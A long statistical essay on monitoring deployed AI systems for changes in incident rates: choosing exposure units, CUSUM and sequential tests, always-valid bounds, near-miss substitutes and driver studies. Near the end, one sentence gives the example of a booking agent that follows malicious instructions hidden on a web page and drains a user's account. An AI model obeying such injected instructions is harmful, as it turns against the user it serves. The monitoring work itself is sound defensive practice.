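Fifty years ago, software engineers debated whether to measure time by use or by the calendar. According to *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002), every model of software failures up to 1975 used calendar time, and the models did not transfer well. For example, a 1972 model had a parameter that depended on how a project's staffing varied over time, and the best formula for that parameter differed from project to project.

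Musa (1975), in *A theory of software reliability and its application*, measured the time between failures as execution time, the time a processor actually spends running the program. Musa and Ackerman (1989) give the reasoning in *Quantifying Software Validation*: "A piece of software that is never executed never fails." A separate step in Musa's theory converted the results into dates for project managers. Musa applied the theory to four software projects, and a later NASA workshop paper, Musa's *Software Reliability Modeling*, reported that it had been applied to more than 20 systems.

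Their example of a test log shows how much calendar time and execution time can differ. The third failure came seven days after the second, and the fourth came one day after the third. In calendar time, failures seem to be speeding up sharply. In execution time, the gaps were 113 and 81 seconds, which is no evidence of a speedup. The program ran for only about 11 hours during the 73-day test.

Lyu reports substantial evidence that execution time works better than calendar time in models of how software improves as engineers fix it. The US National Academies criticise these models for depending heavily on time, and point out that corrections sometimes introduce new defects, so reliability doesn't improve steadily. That is a good reason to distrust a smooth curve of improvement, however time is measured, and to look for change-points, since a bad correction would produce one.

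### One clock for everyone or one for each user

Musa and Ackerman add up execution time over all the processors running the software. This gives pooled exposure, the total use by everyone, which is also the measure in the hotel examples. The alternative is to give each user or vehicle a separate clock that starts at zero when that user or vehicle starts.

An update that reaches everyone on 1 May falls at a single point on the pooled axis but is spread out on the per-user axis, because one customer has held 100 conversations by then and another has held ten. Suppose equal numbers of customers joined the hotel assistant at the start of each of the ten months before the update, and each holds ten conversations a month. The update doubles the rate from 5 to 10 per million. The company follows everyone for ten more months and plots the rate against each customer's own conversation count. Nobody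 had the new version in their first ten conversations, a tenth of customers had it in their next ten, and so on. The rate therefore climbs from 5 to 10 in ten equal steps, which the company could easily mistake for customers becoming careless with experience.

Learning and wear depend on how much each user has used a system. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched off these approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. These changes could plausibly alter how often the agent does damage,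 and they happen on different dates for different users.

Some of the difference may be due to who stays. The accounts in these figures had existed for at most about five months, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged around five a day. These people may have been less cautious from the start. Following the same accounts from their first session would separate learning from this selection effect.

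On the pooled axis, users' learning looks like a change in the system whenever the share of newcomers changes. Suppose an agent causes 2 incidents per thousand sessions during a user's first 50 sessions and 1 per thousand afterward. If newcomers' share of all sessions grows from 20% to 50%, the overall rate rises from 1.2 to 1.5 per thousand, although the rate at each level of experience stays the same. Claude Code had an influx of this size when its user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

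The pooled axis is suited to testing whether an update changed the rate, and the per-user axis to testing whether people or parts change with use. A third clock restarts with every conversation and is suited to faults that appear only after many messages. The methods for many units in the previous section assume a shared change-point, so an analyst has to choose an axis on which the units could plausibly change at the same point. For novice drivers who improve after 60 hours at the wheel, that axis is each driver's own hours, while for an update it is the date.

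Keeping the date does not mean giving up exposure. In Zheng and colleagues' model, the rate for vehicle i on day t is

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) · xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the distance the vehicle drove that day and λ₀(t) is the rate per mile that all vehicles share. A step in λ₀ then hits every car on the same date, and a car that stayed in the garage contributes nothing. *Modelling and understanding count processes through a Markov-modulated non-homogeneous Poisson process framework* (2020) has a similar division of labour. Its model has a rate that switches between hidden levels, and the rescaling of time applies to the events but leaves the switches on the original clock. In a staged rollout, where there is no common date, the analyst can start each user's clock at the moment that user received the new version.

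When both kinds of change are possible, one regression can include both:

log(expected count) = log(exposure) + f(user's earlier use) + δ·X

where f is a curve for experience and X marks use after the update. This works only if the record includes beginners and experienced users on both sides of the update. If everybody had started on the same day and used the assistant equally often, experience and date would be the same variable, and no amount of data could separate them.

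### Choosing the unit

*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Williams, 2014) lists "natural units" that can replace hours for software in general, including transactions, telephone calls, queries and calls to a programming interface. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls, where a tool call is one use of an outside program, such as a search or a payment. Each unit has a weakness. In the table, "job" means whatever the customer wanted done.

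| Unit | Suits | What raises the rate though each job is as safe as before |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Harm from a single answer | Customers put a whole job into one request |
| Conversation | Harm that builds up over several messages | Customers do several jobs in one conversation |
| Token (a word or piece of a word) | Errors scattered through long outputs | A new version writes shorter answers |
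| Task-hour | Agents that work unattended | A new version works faster |
| Tool call | Harm from individual actions | A new version needs fewer calls per job |
| User at risk in a given week | Harm to people | Each user does more jobs a week |

An update can itself change the exposure when exposure is measured in tokens, task-hours or tool calls. If a new version books the same hotels with half as many tool calls and makes the same number of mistakes, its rate per tool call doubles. An agent that makes thousands of pointless calls would look very safe by the same measure. Execution time has the same problem. Musa and Ackerman acknowledge that it depends on processor speed, so moving a program to a faster machine raises its failures per hour of execution. Analysts comparing versions should prefer a unit that customers determine, such as jobs requested. Rates per tool call are more useful afterward,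 for working out where in a job the errors arise.

The share of users who have an incident can understate a rise in the incident rate, because it counts each person once, however many incidents they have. For example, Mengesha and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 1 per user per week, 63% of users have at least one. Doubling the average raises that share only to 86%. When incidents are rare, the share changes roughly in proportion to the rate, unless a few heavy users have most of the incidents.

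The choice of unit also depends on what an organisation can observe. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it cannot reliably group the requests that other companies' agents send to its models into sessions, so for these it analysed 998,481 individual tool calls. Long jobs are overrepresented in such a sample, because a job with 100 calls is twenty times as likely to supply a given call as a job with five. A per-job estimate would have to weight each call by one divided by the number of calls in its job. The company that built the agent can usually see that number, but Anthropic cannot.

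Several units of use may be available. For Claude Code, another report by Anthropic gives about 400,000 sessions in its sample, from about 235,000 people, and an average of 20 hours of use a week. If that average had risen from 10 hours, incidents per user would have doubled even if the rate per hour had stayed constant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, combines active users, tokens and spending into a usage index, and recalculates its results with one or two components left out. Such an index can indicate whether incidents grew faster than use, but it can't give a rate, because a point on the index doesn't correspond to any specific amount of use.

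### When the mix of use changes

In Musa and Ackerman's model, the rate per unit of use stays constant only if both the software and its operational profile stay the same. The operational profile is their term for the inputs a program receives and how often it receives each one. Williams gives the example of a program with one fault left in operation A and nine in operation B, and weights each fault by how often users run the operation that contains it. Users run A 90% of the time and B 10%, so Williams gets a total of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. If users switched to running B 90% of the time, the total for the same program would be 8.2.

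AI agents are also doing longer jobs. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn in Claude Code stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic notes that the growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that more capable models were not the only cause. Suppose an agent causes one incident per 10,000 tool calls, a short job takes 10 calls and a long one takes 110. When 10% of jobs are long, the average job takes 20 calls and the rate is 2 incidents per thousand jobs. When 30% are long, the average is 40 calls and the rate is 4 per thousand. With one request per job, the incident rate per request has doubled, even though the model and the risk per call are the same.

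Here, counting tool calls would remove the false change, but it would not help if each call in the new jobs were riskier. In that case, the remedy is to stratify, which means estimating a separate rate for each type of task. Suppose an update to the hotel assistant halves the rate for both simple bookings and group bookings while a marketing campaign brings in more groups.

| Type of booking | Before: conversations (millions) | Before: incidents | Before: rate per million | After: conversations (millions) | After: incidents | After: rate per million |
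|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9 | 18 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Group | 1 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| All | 10 | 38 | 3.8 | 10 | 55 | 5.5 |

The overall rate rises by 45% even though the rate for each kind of work has halved. In the regression, the analyst gives each type its own α and offset and lets them share one δ. The estimated factor is then 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.79. To get a single figure, the analyst can apply both periods' rates to the same mix. With the earlier mix of 90% simple bookings, the rate falls from 3.8 to 1.9.

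Both results are true, but they measure different things. Customers as a whole had more unwanted rooms per conversation than before, which matters to whoever pays the refunds. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that exposure is part of the definition of what an evaluation measures, not a correction to make afterward. The distinction is clearest when the update itself attracted the riskier work, for instance by making group bookings possible, because stratifying then removes part of the update's effect.

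Stratifying requires enough incidents of each type to estimate a rate, and 60 incidents are too few for twenty types. The method of sorting jobs into types must also stay the same. Anthropic uses Claude to classify tool calls, and any developer with millions of records would probably need a model to do this. If the classifier changes along with the assistant, borderline jobs can move between types and shift the rates in both.

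### Errors in measured exposure

Like a constant reporting probability, a constant percentage error in exposure cancels out when the analyst compares two rates, but an error that changes between the two periods biases the comparison. Suppose the company shortens the silence required before a customer's next message counts as a new conversation, and the number of conversations rises by a third overnight. With the same number of incidents, the incident rate falls by a quarter. If the new rule arrives in the same release as a new model, the model will appear to have improved. The company can avoid this by keeping the raw logs and recounting both periods under one rule.

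Coarse mileage records can make the incident rate appear to change within a reporting period when it didn't. California publishes test mileage by month, and Zheng and colleagues divide each vehicle's total evenly among the days. Suppose a car drives 3,000 miles in June, all of them after the 15th, and has 12 disengagements. Its true rate is 4 per thousand miles. Dividing the mileage evenly assigns 1,500 miles to each half of the month, so the rate appears to rise from zero to 8 per thousand, and G for a change in mid-June is 16.6. An analyst who has only monthly exposure totals is safer looking for changes only between months.

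Random errors in measured exposure cause overdispersion, meaning that incident counts vary more than a Poisson model predicts. If the measured figure is off by about 15% in either direction from month to month, the variance rises from 5 to about 5.6 in a month with 5 expected incidents, and from 40 to about 76 in a month with 40. A Poisson model therefore underestimates the risk of false alarms, especially when counts are large.

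Musa and Ackerman's solution was to build usage meters into the product and have customers send in the readings, both regularly and with every failure report. Operators of online AI systems already have such meters, but outsiders rarely see the readings, so they have to build an estimate from several sources or use a proxy. For deepfake software, Abraham and colleagues use the number of GitHub stars (bookmarks on a code-sharing site).

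Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure for their chatbot study by combining numbers of weekly users, shares of web traffic and OpenAI's 0.15% figure. They assumed that each year's estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, as a 95% range. If the errors in the two years are independent, the estimated threefold growth in exposure could be anything from about 1.7-fold to 5.3-fold. Some errors surely affect both years, though. If 0.15% is wrong for other companies' chatbots, it is wrong in both years, and much of the error cancels when the years are compared. But OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the period, so the second year's estimate depends more on chatbots for which nobody had published a figure.

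## Detecting a change while the system is running

So far the travel company has had a complete log. To withdraw a bad update quickly, it must look for a change while the blocks are still coming in.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the company tests every week whether the incident rate has risen, using an ordinary test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If each test uses only that week's data, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is 93%. If each test uses all the data since launch, the tests overlap, and the chance is only about a third after 50 tests, but it keeps rising. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that if any test of this kind is repeated forever, it will eventually raise a false alarm about a model that has not changed.

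Netflix had a tool that gave a new release to a small share of users and compared it with the old one, using tests designed to be run once. According to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022), developers ran these tests several times per release to catch problems early. Software engineers call this practice "peeking".

Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms in a setting closer to AI incidents. Many companies have a language model, the judge, score their product's answers, and a silent update to the judge can look like a change in the product. To catch such updates, Li had the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of 200 items that people had already labelled. When the judge had not changed, an ordinary test on the most recent scores, repeated after each new score,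 raised a false alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another. When the judge did change, 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset raised the alarm before the change.

The company could use a stricter test and raise an alarm only when a single block contains 12 or more incidents. At 4 incidents per million conversations, that happens by chance about once in 1,100 blocks. But if the rate doubles to 8, only about one block in nine reaches 12, so the company would wait nine million conversations on average for an alarm. The test would have raised no alarm in the ten-block record, where the largest count was 10. Its weakness is that it doesn't combine evidence across blocks, although three blocks with 9, 8 and 10 incidents are much stronger evidence than any one of them.

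### Adding up the evidence with a CUSUM

A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries the evidence forward. The analyst chooses λ0, the normal incident rate, and λ1, a higher rate worth catching. A block with N incidents in exposure E changes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two rates by

N·ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0)·E

Dividing by ln(λ1/λ0) puts the evidence in units of incidents, and the running score is then

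S = max(0, previous S + N − k·E), where k = (λ1 − λ0) / ln(λ1/λ0)

Each incident adds 1 to the score S, and each unit of exposure subtracts k, but S cannot fall below zero. The company raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. Without the floor at zero, a long quiet period would build up a large negative score, and a later rise in incidents would have to offset it before triggering an alarm.

For the ten-block record from the section on complete records, setting λ0 = 4 and λ1 = 8 incidents per million conversations gives k = 4/ln 2 = 5.77. None of the first five blocks has more than 5 incidents, so S stays at 0. Block 6 has 9, which raises S to 3.23, and over the next four blocks S rises to 5.46, 9.69, 10.92 and 11.15. With a threshold of 9, the alarm comes in block 8, three million conversations after the apparent change.

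The last point before the alarm at which S was zero gives a rough estimate of when the rate changed. Here that is the end of block 5, the same date that the analysis of the complete record gave. The alarm itself is not an estimate of this date, and Farran criticises existing monitoring methods for conflating the two. After an alarm, the company can run the retrospective methods on all the data it has collected.

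The formula includes exposure, so blocks can differ in size. It subtracts 23.1 for a month with 4 million conversations and 2.9 for a month with half a million. It is hard to choose the best way to allow for changing exposure. In *Early Detection of a Change in Poisson Rate*, Mei, Han and Tsui (2011) proved that one family of methods, which estimates the new rate from the data, is optimal in the long run, but found in simulations that two cruder families were sometimes more efficient. A fixed threshold gives roughly the same number of false alarms per million conversations, so if use quadruples, staff will see about four times as many false alarms a month.

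### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, the company simulates an assistant that never gets worse. It draws a random count for each block from a Poisson distribution with mean 4, updates S until it passes the threshold, and records the number of blocks that took. The average over thousands of repetitions is the average run length, which is the typical wait for a false alarm. The company adjusts the threshold until this wait is acceptably long. Running the same simulation with a mean of 8 gives the detection delay.

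| Threshold | Average blocks until a false alarm | Average blocks to detect a doubling | Alarm in the ten-block record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 165 | about 3 | block 7 |
| 7 | about 700 | about 4 | block 8 |
| 9 | about 2,900 | about 5 | block 8 |

Each extra point on the threshold roughly doubles the wait for a false alarm and adds about half a block to the detection delay. A threshold between 7 and 8 gives the same number of false alarms as the single-block rule but detects a doubling of the incident rate in about four blocks instead of nine.

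If a block takes a week, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every three years on average. The wait varies widely, though, and the chance of a false alarm in the first year is about 27%. A company that runs twenty such charts, one for each kind of incident, should expect a false alarm on one of them every eight weeks. A small or slow change may go undetected for a very long time, because S tends to fall back to zero whenever the rate is under k.

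All of these figures treat λ0 as known, but the company estimated it from 20 incidents in five blocks, with a standard error of 0.9. If the true rate had always been 5, a threshold of 9 would give a false alarm roughly every 100 blocks instead of every 2,900. Overdispersion has a similar effect. A true rate of 4, with counts that have twice the variance of a Poisson process, would also give a false alarm roughly every 100 blocks.

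Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026) studied poorly known baselines in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*. They found that if incidents average one every ten periods, even 1,000 periods of normal data leave the false-alarm rate badly uncertain. Earlier advice was to collect at least 200 periods before monitoring. They propose keeping k as it is but setting the threshold as though the normal rate were at the upper end of its confidence interval. They tested this on cases of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among travellers returning from 86 countries, using three years of data as the baseline and monitoring for seven years. The ordinary thresholds produced 26 alarms, 12 of them false, while the adjusted ones produced 10, one of them false.

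The ordinary thresholds caught 14 real outbreaks, but the adjusted ones caught only nine. (The researchers counted an alarm as false if they could find no published report of an outbreak, so some of the "false" alarms may have been real.) For the travel company, the adjustment would greatly delay detection. The upper 95% limit on its baseline is 5.8 incidents per million, slightly above k. To guarantee a wait of 165 blocks before a false alarm at that rate, the company would need a threshold of about 30, and a doubling would then take around 14 blocks to detect. Five blocks are therefore too few for a dependable alarm, and a company that wants one should start counting long before the update that worries it.

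The ordinary method fails when the baseline has no incidents, which is common for serious harms. The estimated rate is zero, so k and the threshold are zero too, and the first incident sets off the alarm. The upper limit still works. With no incidents in five million conversations, it is 3 divided by 5, or 0.6 per million.

### The maximised sequential test

A CUSUM requires the analyst to name λ1 in advance. The maximised sequential probability ratio test instead uses whichever higher rate fits the data best. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which receives weekly data from electronic health records, uses it to watch all new childhood vaccines for adverse reactions. If c incidents have occurred since monitoring began, and μ were expected at the normal rate, the test statistic whenever c is above μ is

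LLR = (μ − c) + c·ln(c/μ)

Kulldorff and Silva (2017) calculated exact thresholds for it in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*. The analyst first fixes the length of monitoring as the number of incidents expected at the normal rate. For 40 expected incidents and a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, the threshold is 3.77.

Ten blocks with 4 incidents expected in each make exactly 40. After block 8 the company has 47 incidents against 32 expected, and the statistic is 3.07. After block 9 it has 54 against 36, which gives 3.90 and an alarm, one block later than the CUSUM with a threshold of 9. (The two thresholds make different promises, so this isn't a fair race.)

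The maximised test counts from the beginning, so the five normal blocks dilute the evidence from the later ones, and more normal blocks would dilute it further. If the rate doubled after twenty normal blocks and the counts matched their expected values, the test would take eight more blocks to raise an alarm, even if the monitoring period were extended to fit them. The CUSUM would take five, however long the quiet period had been. The maximised test is therefore best for checking whether a new product is worse than its predecessor from the first day, which is the usual question about a vaccine. A company could restart the test at every update, but it would need to divide the 5% among the restarts.

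In Kulldorff and Silva's tables, a test of this kind that runs until 20 incidents would normally have occurred detects a doubling of the incident rate 92% of the time. On average, the signal comes when about 7 incidents would have been expected. The test detects a 50% increase only 45% of the time. In its basic form, it can raise an alarm at the first incident if that comes within about the first 1% of the exposure in which one would be expected. They also found that requiring at least three incidents before any alarm lowers the threshold for the rest of the period, which raises the chance of detecting a doubling to 94% and slightly shortens the average wait.

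### Bounds that hold at every look

The maximised test needs an end date, and a CUSUM left running will eventually raise a false alarm. Always-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how often anyone checks the results.

These tests work like a series of bets against the claim that the incident rate is still λ0. A gambler starts with $1 and bets the money on each stretch of data in turn, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. While it is true, the gambler's expected fortune stays at $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the gambler could stop at $20 and come out ahead on average. So if the company raises an alarm when the fortune reaches $20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the product.

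Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, built such a test for customer-support calls and crash reports. For one particular alternative, in which the rate is r times λ0, the fortune is the likelihood ratio,

r^N · e^(−(r − 1)·λ0·t)

where N is the number of incidents in exposure t. Nobody knows r in advance, so Lindon and Kallus spread the stake over many values of r according to a gamma distribution with mean 1. The result, a mixture likelihood ratio, has a simple formula:

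M = φ^φ / (φ + L)^(φ + N) × Γ(φ + N)/Γ(φ) × e^L

Here L is the number of incidents expected at the normal rate, and φ controls how tightly the stake concentrates near "no change". The test depends only on the totals N and L, so it can handle daily and weekly cycles if the analyst can build them into L.

With φ = 1, M for the ten-block record is 5.6 after block 9 and 8.2 after block 10, still far below 20. Another block with 8 incidents would raise it to 27. The stronger guarantee therefore delays the company's alarm by several blocks compared with the CUSUM. M grows more slowly because part of the stake was bet on falls in the rate and on very large rises, and because the five normal blocks reduced M.

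Lindon and Kallus also adapted the test to compare two versions running side by side, which doesn't require knowing λ0. In one experiment, a streaming company gave some Android users rewritten code that should have reduced errors. The new code had a bug that crashed playback, support calls jumped, and the test detected the difference almost immediately. The company now monitors all its active experiments this way. If the versions are equally good, the test may never stop. In the earlier Netflix work, Lindon and colleagues added a rule that ends a trial once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

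In Li's comparison, an always-valid test raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams. A relative of the CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated on 60 separate streams, had similar false-alarm rates of 8% and 3% on the two datasets. But when a slightly more lenient model replaced the judge, the always-valid test detected the change in 97% and 83% of runs, and the calibrated detector in only 8% and 40%. In the booking example, by contrast, the CUSUM was quicker. Li's detectors were monitoring several scores at once for a small shift, with a single calibrated threshold across all of them, so the result may reflect that setup more than CUSUMs in general.

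The guarantee also holds only if its assumptions do. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested always-valid detectors on real streams of forecasts, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold because the data did not meet the theory's assumptions. The automatic response to the alarms caused the damage. The paper recommends running any such monitor on data known to be clean and publishing how often it raises an alarm. For incidents, independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and a burst of linked incidents would sharply increase M whether or not the assistant had changed.

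### How long rare incidents take

The likelihood ratio also gives a limit on how quickly anyone can detect a change in rare incidents. For a doubling, r = 2, and its logarithm is N·ln 2 − λ0·t. Once the rate has doubled, N grows by about 2·λ0 per unit of exposure, so the evidence grows by

(2·ln 2 − 1)·λ0 ≈ 0.386·λ0

Lindon and Kallus proved that their mixture test eventually accumulates evidence at the same rate. Suppose a company watches many kinds of incident and wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm about each. The evidence then has to reach ln(1000) = 6.91. If the incident rate has doubled, the evidence grows by an average of 0.386 for each incident expected at the old rate, so it reaches the threshold after about 6.91/0.386, or 18, expected incidents. About 36 will have happened by then. If the old rate was one per 10 million conversations, that takes about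 180 million conversations.

| Change in the rate | Evidence per incident expected at the old rate | Expected incidents needed | Conversations needed, at one per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 0.153 | 45 | 450 million |
| Rises by half | 0.108 | 64 | 640 million |
| Doubles | 0.386 | 18 | 180 million |
| Triples | 1.296 | 5.3 | 53 million |
| Rises tenfold | 14.03 | 0.5 | 5 million |

Detecting the doubling would take under three weeks for a service with 10 million conversations a day, but seven and a half years for an assistant with 2 million a month. The developer would have replaced that assistant many times by then.

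These are the shortest average waits possible for any test that has the same false-alarm guarantee and is certain to detect the change eventually. They assume that the analyst knows the old rate exactly, has guessed the size of the change correctly and starts the test when the change happens. Spreading the stake over many values of r, with φ = 1, raises the requirement for a doubling from 18 expected incidents to about 24. Comparing two versions side by side raises it to about 41 for each version, or more than 400 million conversations with each. If the analyst accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm instead of 0.1%, the basic test still needs about 80 million conversations.

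Detecting a halving of the incident rate takes two and a half times as much exposure as detecting a doubling, so a company will usually find out that an update made things worse well before it could confirm that a fix worked.

### Near-misses as substitutes

The time needed to detect a change depends on the number of incidents, so counting a more frequent event can shorten it. Road-safety researchers have long done this. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports that a large American study of everyday driving recorded hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) examines hard braking as a substitute for crashes and cites an estimate that confirming the safety of automated driving from crashes alone would take decades of data.

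For the booking assistant, a near-miss might be a ticket that the customer cancels at the confirmation screen. If near-misses occur once per 100,000 conversations, 100 times as often as the rare incident above, detecting a doubling in their rate would take 1.8 million conversations instead of 180 million. But the company wants to know about incidents, so counting near-misses helps only if the two rates rise together.

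*From Lagging to Leading* repeats two conditions for a valid substitute from an earlier study of near-crashes. The two kinds of event should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. The first condition matters because near-misses with other causes can hide a change in the fault behind the real incidents. Suppose only a tenth of the cancelled tickets come from that fault, and the rest from customers changing their minds. If the fault becomes twice as common, total near-misses rise by just 10%. Detecting that rise takes about 143 million conversations, in which about 1,430 near-misses would be expected without the change, so nearly all of the advantage of counting near-misses is lost. The company would do better to sort the cancellations by cause and count only the relevant tenth. These occur about once per million conversations, so detecting a doubling would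 take 18 million conversations.

Near-misses and incidents can also move in opposite directions. A new safeguard turns incidents into near-misses, as the retailer's payment check did, so near-misses rise while customers become safer. If an update weakens the safeguard, near-misses fall because more of them become incidents. Most of these studies also measure correlation across drivers or roads, which doesn't show that the two rates will move together after a software change.

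The rarest and worst incidents may occur without the usual near-misses. *Simulating the Unseen* warns that a model can do well on substitute measures but still fail to capture extreme cases. For example, a booking assistant that misreads dates will cause many cancelled tickets, but one that follows malicious instructions hidden on a web page might drain a user's account without any earlier cancellations.

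*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that, for generative AI, a measure chosen in advance detects a change quickly if it happens to match what changes, but may have almost no power if it doesn't. The paper proposes letting the measure adapt as data arrive. The betting argument still holds if each bet is placed before seeing the data that settle it. This seems useful for finding unexpected problems, but an alarm from a changing measure doesn't estimate any particular incident rate.

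### Testing performance in clinical AI

In a position paper, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose formal monitoring for AI in medicine. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They say that clinicians mostly check performance manually and occasionally, and may notice a decline only after it has harmed patients.

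They want hospitals to treat monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests that compare a sample of cases from before deployment with a sample from afterward. The first test asks whether the data have changed, for example because a hospital has bought new scanners or started to see older patients. If they have, the second asks whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a margin τ fixed in advance:

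H0: M0 − M1 ≤ τ, against H1: M0 − M1 > τ

where M0 and M1 are the performance scores, such as accuracy, in the two periods. A further step looks for the groups of patients for whom it fell most, since an average can hide them.

Unlike counting incidents, measuring accuracy requires the hospital to know the correct answer for every sampled case, including the ones the model got right. In medicine, that answer may be expensive or arrive months later. But the hospital doesn't depend on anyone reporting a failure, and the number of sampled cases gives the exposure. The approach suits common errors. If a model's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, about 340 labelled cases from each period give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level, taking τ as zero. For a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample would have to be impractically large, so the only practical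 option is to look for the incidents themselves.

The proposal compares two periods and doesn't estimate when the change occurred. Dolin and colleagues considered Bayesian change-point detection, which would estimate the date. They objected that it needs well-calibrated priors, which clinics rarely have, and that it doesn't show which patients are affected. They describe detecting gradual decline as an open problem, and they don't cover generative models such as chatbots. A hospital that repeated the two-sample test every month would also raise its chance of a false alarm, unless it used a sequential test instead.

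## Studies of vehicles with measured exposure

Few AI systems have a public record of both their incidents and their use. Self-driving cars are the main exception, because regulators collect incident reports and some companies publish their mileage. But the closest worked example of a change-point model for repeated incidents, measured against amount of use, concerns human drivers.

### When new drivers become safer

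Li's 2015 dissertation, the source of several methods for records that cover many units, used a study of 42 newly licensed teenage drivers in Virginia. For 18 months, researchers recorded their driving with cameras, accelerometers and GPS, so the incident count did not depend on reports. An incident was a crash or a near-crash, in which the driver avoided a crash only with an evasive manoeuvre at the limit of what the car could do. The teenagers had 37 crashes and 242 near-crashes. Eight event times were missing, which left 271 events for the analysis.

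Li measured each driver's exposure in hours of driving rather than miles because US licensing rules for new drivers typically set their requirements in hours. The drivers logged 251 hours on average, with totals ranging from 57 to 562.

In the model Li preferred, every driver's incident rate changes at the same number of hours, but each driver has their own rates before and after the change. The estimated change point is 73 hours, with a 95% interval from 46 to 94. The average rate falls from 32 to 21 incidents per 1,000 hours.

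Earlier studies had tracked risk by calendar time. In *Variability in Crash and Near-Crash Risk among Novice Teenage Drivers*, Guo, Simons-Morton and colleagues (2014) divided the same 18 months into three-month blocks. The drivers had 9.2, 7.9, 5.9, 5.8, 4.2 and 5.8 incidents per 10,000 kilometres. The largest drop came after month six, roughly where previous research had placed the change. This is close to the 73-hour change-point for the typical driver, who had logged 68 hours after five months and 82 after six. For individual drivers, the two measures can differ greatly. A driver who spread 562 hours evenly over the study would have passed 73 hours in the third month, while the driver with 57 hours never reached it.

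The evidence for a step is weaker than the interval suggests. If all drivers have the same pair of rates, the best date for the change is 65 hours, and Li's estimates imply 92 incidents in about 2,730 hours of driving before it and 179 in about 7,790 hours after it. For these counts, G, the measure of fit from the section on complete records, is 8.5. That exceeds AIC's penalty of 4 for a change, so AIC would select the step. But the lowest of the thresholds for a date found by searching was 8.68, so the step narrowly fails a significance test. Several other studies have found that new drivers' crash rates fall in the first months, so the improvement is hardly in doubt, but it is much less certain that it happens in one step.

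### Why the same drivers give different dates

Li fitted several models to these drivers, which differ in what they assume the drivers have in common.

| What the drivers share | Change-point (hours) | Incidents per 1,000 hours before | Incidents per 1,000 hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date and both rates | 65 | 34 | 23 |
| The date only | 73 | 32 on average | 21 on average |
| The date and both rates, within a group of 14 | 52 | 49 | 54 |
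| The date and both rates, within a group of 13 | 109 | 28 | 13 |
| The date and both rates, within a group of 11 | 150 | 19 | 12 |
| Both rates, but not the date | 96, 164 and 279 | 40 | 13 |

When the model gives all drivers the same change point but lets their incident rates differ, about half of them improve after 73 hours and the rest get worse. Much of this split could be due to chance, because a typical driver had two or three incidents in the first 73 hours and about four afterward, which is far too few to estimate two rates. Even if every driver's rate had fallen by 30%, nearly four in ten drivers would have appeared to get worse.

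The later three-group model in *A Bayesian finite mixture change-point model* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2018) leaves out the four drivers who had no incidents. It gives every group a change-point whether or not the group's rate changed. For the 14 riskiest drivers, the estimated change-point is at 52 hours, but the 95% interval is 28 to 68 incidents per 1,000 hours before it and 44 to 64 after it, so there is no real sign that the rate changed. The intervals before and after also overlap in the other two groups. The method's accuracy is also a concern, because it did worst in the simulated setting designed to resemble these drivers.

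The groups seem to reflect the drivers' level of risk more than the timing of changes in it. Guo and colleagues had sorted the same teenagers by overall incident rate and found that risk declined over time only in the moderate-risk group. Of the 38 drivers, 28 fall into matching groups in the two analyses.

Li's last model is nonparametric, so it doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. Each driver has a change-point, and the prior makes it likely that several drivers share one. Li then grouped the drivers by estimated date into three clusters of 22, 12 and 4. However, the model gives every driver the same rates, about 40 incidents per 1,000 hours before the change and 13 after it, so any difference in how risky the drivers are can only appear as a difference in dates.

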